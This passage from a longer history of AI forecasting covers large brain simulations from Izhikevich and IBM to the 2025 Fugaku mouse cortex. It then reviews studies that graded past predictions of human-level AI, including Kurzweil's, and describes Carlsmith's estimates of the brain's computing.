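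Judging from Izhikevich's run, a real-time simulation would need 117 million processors as fast as his. In a lecture reported in TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, he suggested that just under a million might be enough by 2016. Each would have to be about 117 times as fast as in 2005, which means doubling in speed about every 19 months. Other accounts give 2016 as the earliest possible date, and that limit has held, because no human-sized simulation described here has run in real time.

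Spaun, a model completed in 2012, could recognise handwritten characters, count, and draw its answers with a simulated arm. It had 2.5 million neurons, while Izhikevich's network, which performed no task, had 40,000 times as many.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM simulated networks on increasingly large supercomputers. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) reported a run with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, which IBM compared to a cat's cortex. The run filled the 144 terabytes of memory on a machine with 147,456 processors, or about 16 bytes per synapse. At that rate, simulating a human brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 1,600 to 16,000 terabytes. Modha expected simulations to reach human scale by about 2019.

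Modha's team reached that size in 2012, when it used Sequoia, which had about 1,600 terabytes of memory, to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The network had six times as many neurons as a brain, but it ran 1,542 times slower than real time. A computer 1,542 times as fast as Sequoia would be eleven times as fast as LineShine. Modha's forecast came true seven years early if he meant size alone, but it has not come true if he meant a human-sized network running in real time.

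Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, had responded to the 2009 announcement with an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer. He accused Modha of "mass deception" and called the paper a "hoax", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. IBM's program treated each neuron as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires. Markram's group modelled the branches of each neuron separately, because signals can interact there before they reach the cell body.

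Markram was right that a cat-sized network of simple units is not a cat's brain. But his own approach was much slower to scale up, and nobody had shown that intelligence required its extra detail.

### Markram's ten years

Soon after Blue Brain began in 2005, Markram said it "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. But in Computerwoche's *Blue brain power* he suggested that faster processors and more memory could make it possible to simulate the entire human brain within a decade. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, without that qualification, that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Fildes reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. He promised that if it worked, his team would send a hologram to speak at TED.

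In January 2013 the European Commission chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project for one of two research grants worth about a billion euros. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that many neuroscientists were furious, partly because money for other research was scarce. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The following year the project dissolved the small executive committee that Markram belonged to.

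The new leaders turned the project towards tools that other scientists could use. It had cost about €600 million by the time it ended in 2023. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared set of databases and software called EBRAINS, and computers with neuron-like circuits, but it did not produce a simulated human brain. Orbiter (2019) had already concluded that Markram "did not succeed" when it marked the tenth anniversary of his talk.

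Large simulations still had value after the change of aims. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) made a much more modest case for them than Markram had at TED, arguing that neuroscientists would probably need them to connect the behaviour of single neurons with that of whole brain systems. A simulation can do this even if it never thinks, because researchers can compare its signals with measurements and correct the model.

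Blue Brain continued separately. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its most important recent model, which was released in 2024 and represents part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. Even if the number of simulated neurons doubled every year, reaching human scale would take another 14 years.

This model's wiring was also partly invented. Blue Brain's researchers placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them wherever their branches came close enough, and then removed connections until the density matched experiments. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this gives a brain realistic only "in the statistical sense". In Blue Brain's defence, no complete map of the real wiring existed when the project began. The model's simulated activity did resemble recordings from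 living animals. But different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce the same activity, so a match doesn't show that the model has the right ones.

### Networks as large as a brain

Other groups kept building larger networks from simpler neurons. The table compares the size and speed of these networks with the runs by Izhikevich and IBM, and with a more detailed 2025 model of a mouse's cortex.

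| Year | Network | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Izhikevich, human-sized | 100 billion | 10,000 | 4.3 million |
| 2012 | IBM, on Sequoia | 530 billion | 260 | 1,542 |
| 2013 | Japanese and German team, on the K computer | 1.7 billion | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| 2021 | Human-sized cerebellum, on the K computer | 68 billion | 80 | 578 |
| 2023 | Digital Twin Brain, human-sized | 86 billion | 560 | 65 to 119 |
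| 2025 | Mouse cortex, on Fugaku | Almost 10 million | 2,700 | 32 |

The 2013 team wanted to test its software and the K computer, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation*. The team found that memory was the main obstacle to a larger network. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, explained in R&D World that every processor kept one bit for every neuron in the network, to check quickly whether it needed to process an incoming spike. With 86 billion neurons, those bits alone would take up about 11 gigabytes on each of tens of thousands of processors.

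The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of progress, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. By modelling it, Tadashi Yamazaki's group could simulate four-fifths as many neurons as a human brain has with only 5.4 trillion synapses. Unlike most teams working at this scale, the group also checked whether its model reproduced a simple behaviour, the reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. It did, with firing rates in the range measured in animals.

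The Digital Twin Brain, built by Wenlian Lu and colleagues, simulates as many neurons as a whole human brain has, using 14,012 graphics processors. Lu's team took the density of neurons and the connections between regions from brain scans, which divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. Such scans cannot show which neuron connects to which, so the program filled in the individual connections.

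Lu's team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of people looking at pictures. Across the cortex, the correlation with the scans was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also predicted how strongly people would rate the emotion in the pictures, with a correlation of 0.655. These are better tests than a neuron count, but the scans average the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a network with quite different wiring could produce the same averages.

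More processors might bring this network close to real time. If the work divided perfectly, it would take about 900,000 of the same chips, and AI data centres now have many more chips than that. But the work would not divide perfectly, because spreading a network over more chips means more of its signals have to travel between them.

Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, should make such simulations more efficient because they do most of their work only when a neuron fires. Engineers in Sydney designed one called DeepSouth to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. That would be enough for 10^14 synapses each receiving about two spikes per second, if each spike needs only one operation. Simulating a human brain on it would also require a map of the brain's connections.

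### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 teams led by Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov, of the Allen Institute in Seattle, presented a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex. The simulation has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each simulated neuron has hundreds of compartments, which puts the model at about level 5 of the roadmap. Arkhipov told GeekWire (2025) that far smaller simulations with the same detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

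A human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, 2,100 times as many as the model. If the computing needed rises in proportion, a human version running in real time would need a computer 67,000 times as fast as Fugaku:

2,100 × 32 × 4.4 × 10^17 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s

That estimate is three times the roadmap's figure for level 5. If supercomputer performance doubled every 26 months from LineShine's level, it would take about 30 years to get there. The estimate may be too high, because the mouse model gave each of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes only about 60 neurons, and a larger model might use the machine more efficiently.

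Arkhipov believed that a whole monkey brain, with 6 billion neurons, would already fit on Fugaku, but he warned that being able to run such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The mouse model has no plasticity, so it cannot learn by changing its connections. Its sensory input is crude, and it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole populations of neurons respond. He thought the team would need far more data to fix these faults.

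### Computing or data

Zanichelli, Arkhipov and colleagues think that simulations of mammal brains are now limited by memory and communication speed rather than arithmetic. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, if the program models it as a point or as five compartments. One graphics processor can do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain. But simulating the brain's 70 million neurons takes one to two terabytes of memory, and even a top chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has only 288 gigabytes.

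With the same figures for each neuron, simulating a human brain would need at most 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and LineShine can run at six times that speed. The roadmap's figure for level 5 is about 30,000 times higher than this estimate. So whether today's computers are fast enough depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which is still unknown.

The same researchers consider the lack of data about real brains a more fundamental limit. They say complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the brain. A map of a similar piece of human cortex covers less than a millionth of the brain, and its makers had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when they first released it.

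Experts spent more than three and a half hours checking each neuron. At that rate, checking the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million people a year of full-time work. AI programs that trace neurons have reduced the labour, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Costs would have to fall about ten-thousandfold for the map to cost as little as the Human Brain Project did.

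A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Electron microscopes show where neurons connect but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers could estimate these effects by recording living neurons, but recording is even further behind than mapping. They can record about a million neurons at once in mice, and about a hundred with a single probe in people. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record every neuron in a human brain.

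Some researchers propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply those rules to larger brains. Results from fruit flies are somewhat encouraging, as models built from the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how certain neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But these predictions cover only a few well-studied circuits. Nobody has yet recorded more than nine-tenths of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so researchers can't check a whole-brain model neuron by neuron, even in a fly.

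## 2010 to 2022: researchers check the accuracy of past forecasts

Moravec in 1976 and Markram in 2009 both promised to match or copy a human brain in about ten years, and both failed. A few famous failures can't show how well forecasters do in general, because people remember the boldest predictions best. From about 2010, researchers began to collect old forecasts and grade them in bulk. Some gathered the dates that many people had given for human-level AI, while others checked a long list of predictions by one person, usually Kurzweil.

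### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 from the 1950s onwards, including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

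Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first turned each statement into a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, or the named year if a forecaster said AI was 50 percent likely by then. The predictions were often fifty years apart, and seven forecasters expected AI only after 2100.

Forecasters most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem important, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer this range.

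The researchers also had a theoretical reason to distrust the predicted dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task many times and quickly learn whether they were right. A chess player, for example, finds out within hours whether a plan worked. The forecasters had never seen human-level AI arrive, so they could not have learned from experience how to predict when it would.

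Armstrong and Sotala thought some kinds of progress were easier to predict than others. They called steady progress through work and money "grind", and gave Moore's law as the best example, because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to fairly regular growth. New ideas are much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture, even though they know exactly what needs proving. AI researchers may not even know which ideas they are missing.

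Armstrong and Sotala objected to forecasts of the type "Moore's law hence AI", in which they included Bostrom's 1998 paper. Forecasters who argue this way treat AI as a matter of grind, or sustained work, but often don't show that no new ideas are needed. The criticism only partly fits Bostrom, who made a separate guess about the software. Armstrong and Sotala thought whole brain emulation was one of the few cases where someone had argued convincingly that only grind remained. That now looks generous, since researchers still don't know how much detail an emulation needs.

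### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that a spreadsheet mistake had produced that paper's most striking conclusion, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. The published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached the prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, which matches the number of expert predictions in the paper.

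The label mostly separated people who gave no reasons from people who did. An AI researcher who extrapolated a trend counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist who reported what researchers had told him, counted as an expert. Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups because they explained their reasoning on some occasions and not others. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Katja Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

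Grace worked on AI Impacts, which had already cleaned the data. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the project removed duplicates, survey results that Wang and Potter had entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing forecasts. The number of predictions fell from 95 to 65, but the median date stayed at 2030.

AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The table shows the median dates in predictions made since 2000. "AGI researchers" work directly on artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a person, rather than on particular uses of AI.

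| Group | Number of people | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The groups do differ, although the numbers are small. AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they were already optimistic, since expecting human-level AI soon gives someone more reason to work on it. The difference therefore doesn't show that they know more.

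Armstrong repeated his count for each of these groups. He found that seven of the 13 AGI researchers (54 percent) and 47 percent of futurists had predicted AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of everyone else. He still saw a tendency to choose this range in every group except the last, but called the data "incredibly sparse".

The dates also depend on how the analyst interprets each forecast. AI Impacts gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's rule could treat the second statement as a range and record 50 years. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. On the same cleaned data, this rule gives a median of 2037, seven years later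 than Armstrong's.

Another problem is that 46 of the 65 predictions in the collection came from just three groups, as Muehlhauser (2016) found in a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Five were by the first AI scientists, and 18 were by a close circle of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. The other 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Many of these interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, where researchers working for it would easily find them. A search that started among machine learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

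People who volunteer a prediction may also be unusual, since someone with a surprising view has more reason to publish it than someone who thinks nothing much will happen soon. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than the predictions in the collection.

### Two proposed laws

Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed in 2007 that people predict that AI will arrive just before their own death. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau, who had influenced the idea. Forecasters may do this because they hope a superhuman machine could keep them alive.

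Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that death, about nine would have fallen that close.

AI Impacts tested the same idea by comparing each forecaster's age with the wait they predicted. If the law were true, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about fifteen, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. The hope of being saved by AI therefore doesn't explain the dates in this collection, though some forecasters may well have had that hope.

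Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the claim that forecasters always expect AI in about thirty years. The median wait in AI Impacts' data was 30 years, which fits the claim. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted wait was only 0.13, so later forecasters did not expect a much shorter or longer wait than earlier ones. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they can hardly show that the wait has stayed the same since the 1950s.

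Individual forecasters followed no single pattern. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, came closest to repeatedly postponing his date. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected one in 1978, and in 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any human in about 1994, 16 years later than his 1962 date. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept to 2029, so the wait he predicted shrank from 30 years in 1999 to 19 in 2010. Moravec predicted a wait of ten years in the 1970s and forty or fifty years in 1988.

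AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a reasonable person can keep predicting the same wait, even though this may look like ignoring what has happened in the meantime. Suppose someone believes that each year brings a 3 percent chance of the decisive discovery. The chance that it arrives within 23 years is then about one half. If 23 years pass without it, and the person has learned nothing that changes the 3 percent, the best estimate is another 23 years.

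### Why every date that fell due had failed

Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The people who made them had expected to wait about as long as the other forecasters in the collection. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent predictions might contain the same errors.

AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are a biased sample, because shorter forecasts reach their deadlines sooner. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts have. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of the predictions. A researcher who looked only at the failures would conclude that people had expected AI sooner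 than they really did.

If failed predictions do look like the whole collection, earlier and later forecasters probably behaved differently. The later ones would have had to make fewer long forecasts, to balance the long ones from earlier years that had not yet fallen due. Armstrong and Sotala concluded the opposite. But when AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found similar waits, with differences small enough to be chance. The exception was the six predictions made before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be 1 in 64.

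The failures also could not show whether the remaining forecasts were accurate. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every forecast that it would arrive by then was wrong. All 15 of those forecasts would have failed even if some of the remaining forecasters had chosen exactly the right year. The median predicted date was 2030, so about half of the dates are still in the future at the end of 2026. Only people who predicted that human-level AI would not arrive before some year could already have been right.

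### How optimistic the first AI researchers were

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether a history of wild promises was a reason to discount new forecasts. He traced the best-known predictions to their original texts and concluded that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerated how excited people had been.

His clearest example is a 1970 article by Darrach in *Life* magazine. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Historians have good reason not to rely on this quotation. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, and other people Darrach interviewed also accused him of inventing quotations. Darrach also made mistakes that were easy to check, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot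 Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

The defence of Herbert Simon, another of the founders, is weaker. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. But Simon was describing comparative advantage, which people could keep in some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Simon therefore expected people to go on working in 1980, but he still predicted that machines would be able to do their jobs.

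Even after these corrections, some early researchers were clearly optimistic. Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Others were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, and that designing one might take "very penetrating insights". He gave no date, and neither did most early papers on AI. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to put their expectations in writing.

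The earliest survey he found supports this. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27 percent expected it within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. The famous predictions were therefore more optimistic than those of the field as a whole, at least by the end of this period.

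After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. Wang and Potter found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

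### Kurzweil grades himself

When a forecaster also makes near-term predictions, researchers can check those before the date of the main forecast arrives. Kurzweil made so many that researchers often chose his to test. For example, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses his 1999 book as one of five case studies.

Kurzweil published the first assessment himself, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86 percent, a figure his supporters still repeat. It covers one book's predictions for one year, but the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis presented the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s.

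Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a year or a few years of the predicted date. He thought this fair because he had made his predictions by decade, and because his critics usually said he was wrong by decades or centuries. One disputed prediction was that a supercomputer would perform 20 × 10^15 operations per second by 2009. When he wrote his assessment, the fastest computer had about an eighth of that speed, which left it three doublings short. That is a small error for a ten-year forecast, and Sequoia reached the predicted speed in 2012, but the prediction was still wrong if judged by its 2009 date.

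Whether the predictions about everyday life came true depended more on how words were defined. Kurzweil had written that most portable computers would have no keyboard. Laptops in 2009 all had one, but he counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers and marked himself correct. He had also predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. His evidence included music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. Few readers in 1999 would have understood "embedded in clothing" to include a phone carried in a pocket.

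Kurzweil had some reason to interpret the words broadly. A forecaster in the 1990s could not know what people would call a smartphone, and a grader who looked only at products sold as "personal computers" would miss the most important change. But Kurzweil decided how broadly to read each term after seeing what had happened, and he benefited from those choices.

### Volunteers grade the same book

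Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and organised an independent check of them. Luu reports in *Futurist predictions* that eight people made 506 ratings, about three for each statement. Armstrong rated every statement and one other person rated 68 percent, so these two made more than half of the ratings.

Armstrong found that about half the predictions were right and half were wrong, which he thought was pretty good for ten-year forecasts. Kurzweil had rated the same book's predictions for the same year 86 percent correct. Since the predictions were the same, the difference must come from how the graders divided and interpreted the text.

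For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong prepared 105 statements and recruited more volunteers. As Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports, the graders gave these percentages:

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

This time 34 people returned ratings, and most assessed all 105 statements. The larger group makes the result more reliable than the one for 2009. The result is also much worse for Kurzweil, though he made these predictions twenty years ahead instead of ten.

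Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality. Kurzweil expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room. He also expected equipment that convincingly reproduced the sense of touch to be widely available. Several predictions depended on the same technology and failed together, so the 105 statements amount to far fewer than 105 separate tests of his judgement.

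A grader from the first round commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough only in the previous few years, and someone extending the methods of 1999 would probably not have expected them. This pattern is surprising because Kurzweil based his forecasts on hardware trends. But it is one grader's impression, and nobody seems to have counted the two kinds of prediction separately.

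### Luu's seven percent

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the futurists named in a Wikipedia list, hoping to learn which methods of prediction work. For Kurzweil, he used Wikipedia's list of his predictions, which Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 percent figure, and marked 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent. When he included a few doubtful cases, the result was 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

Luu graded predictions "as written", so he counted a prediction as false if it came true late or only in part. His score can't be compared directly with Kurzweil's, because the list covers other books and other years. The list also omits some successes and some failures. Luu noticed that it left out a 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which came true in 1997. Another missing prediction, from 2001, was that within ten years life expectancy would be rising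 by more than a year every year, which did not happen.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong and volunteers | 172 for 2009 | About half right |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for various years | 7% correct |

The graders disagreed about translating telephones. Kurzweil had expected them to be in common use by 2009, and defended the prediction by pointing to translation apps that became popular that December. Luu marked as false a similar prediction for the early 2000s, and wrote that such translation still worked poorly in 2022. The volunteer who praised Kurzweil's software predictions thought the technology had become usable shortly before 2020. They reached different conclusions because Kurzweil considered whether people used the apps, while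 the other two considered how well the apps worked.

Luu also criticised how Armstrong added up the 2019 results. The 12 percent is the share of individual ratings that were "true", but readers had mistaken it for the share of predictions that came true. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and rounded to the nearest whole number. Only 3 of the 105 predictions then counted as true.

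He was right that the two shares are different, but his method makes Kurzweil look better in some ways and worse in others. It counts 32 predictions, or 30 percent, as false, compared with 52 percent of the individual ratings. Averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle. If seven graders say "true" and three say "false", the average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true", though nobody chose that rating. Neither method gives a result near 86 percent.

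Luu's explanation for the failures is more useful than his percentage. He thought Kurzweil looked at the shape of a growth curve without asking what produced it. Around 2000, chip makers were improving their products faster than the industry had planned, and Kurzweil took this as evidence that growth was speeding up. Luu recalls that engineers expected the spurt to be temporary and knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Teachers were already explaining this to undergraduates. If Luu remembers correctly, specialists could have told Kurzweil that his doubling time was too short well before the slowdown of the mid-2000s made it obvious.

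### Predictions too vague or too easy to grade

Some predictions are too ambiguous to judge even after their date has passed. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that if he meant only that small devices would take over some of a computer's work, the prediction was already true when he made it, because many people in his audience probably had such a device in their pocket. If he meant that computers would no longer exist as separate objects, as he wrote elsewhere that year, it was false.

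Other statements completely puzzled the graders. One of the 105 predictions for 2019 was about how much of people's jobs would consist of learning new skills, and a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked what Kurzweil was talking about. Leaving out such statements makes the graders agree more but also changes the score. Another reader noted that unclear wording can lower a forecaster's score, because a grader who misunderstands a prediction checks a more or less random claim, and most random claims about the future are false.

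The same difficulties affect forecasts on other subjects. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found few lessons in them. Many were too imprecise to judge, and forecasters had rarely said how confident they were, so a grader can't tell whether they thought an event almost certain or only slightly more likely than not.

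He also found that most forecasts had no baseline, such as the score of someone who assumed that nothing would change. This matters for Kurzweil because Luu thought his correct predictions were mostly safe ones. For example, Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be in widespread use by 2019. Their use was already rising steadily when he wrote, so a cautious person with no theory of accelerating progress could have made the same prediction.

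A simple count also gives every prediction the same weight. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing speed of a brain by about 2020. This would count as one miss, the same as a wrong prediction about earrings, even though much of what he expected for the following decades depended on it.

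## 2020: forecasts based on the computing needed to train an AI

By 2020 supercomputers had passed most estimates of the brain's speed, but nobody had used one to produce human-level AI. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI, wanted a better forecast than it could get by comparing computers with brains. One of its researchers, Joseph Carlsmith, reviewed the evidence on how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his results to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI, and when someone could afford it.

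### Four ways to measure a brain

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate a computing speed high enough for any mental task people can do, such as solving a complex programming problem within an hour or reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. He was trained in philosophy, and he warned that all his figures were rough.

He relied most on what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's cells. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that gets the signals right can therefore simplify everything else. His total has three parts:

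FLOP/s for the brain = standard signals between neurons + learning + other kinds of signal

Earlier forecasters had mostly counted the spikes that arrive at synapses. Carlsmith estimated 10^13 to 10^15 of these spikes per second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also counted the computing needed to work out when each neuron fires. Most programs that simulate neurons update every neuron many times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating 10^11 neurons 1,000 times a second takes 10^14 updates a second, about as many as there are spikes.

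The computing needed for each update depends on the neuron model. Izhikevich's simple model needs about 10 FLOP per update, or 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, need about 100 FLOP per update and ten times as many updates, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expected many neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

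The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns. When a program trains a neural network by backpropagation, working backwards through the network to correct it takes about as much computing as running it forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Several of the experts favoured an estimate of this size for the brain. Lennie's energy figures are consistent with it, because more than half of the energy used by the cortex goes on ordinary signalling. If computing is proportional to energy, learning can at most double the total. In some theories, each synapse has many interacting variables, which might multiply the computing needed by as much as 30.

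The brain also sends signals in other ways, for example through chemicals that drift between cells. Carlsmith thought these would add little, because they are mostly slower or less precise than spikes.

The largest uncertainty is how simple a model of a neuron can be. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. The network had to be so large that modelling the whole brain this way would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave the result little weight because a smaller network might be good enough. His range could also be too high. Groups of neurons often behave in similar ways, so a program might not need to model each one. Estimating the brain's computing from the activity of its neurons could also give too high a figure, just as judging an ordinary computer chip by the activity of its transistors would greatly overestimate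 how much arithmetic it does.

Neuroscientists could not settle the matter by experiment. They had known the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found that better data might not be enough. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor that can run the game Donkey Kong. Although they could observe and change anything in the chip, these methods did not reveal how it processed information.

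### Comparisons with programs, energy and data

Moravec's approach, which Carlsmith called the functional method, starts from tissue whose job a program can already do. Moravec's figure for the retina covered only detecting edges and motion. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points.

Researchers have more recently built neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. This estimate depends heavily on how many cells share a network. One of the networks uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but only about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts 2,500 cells at once.

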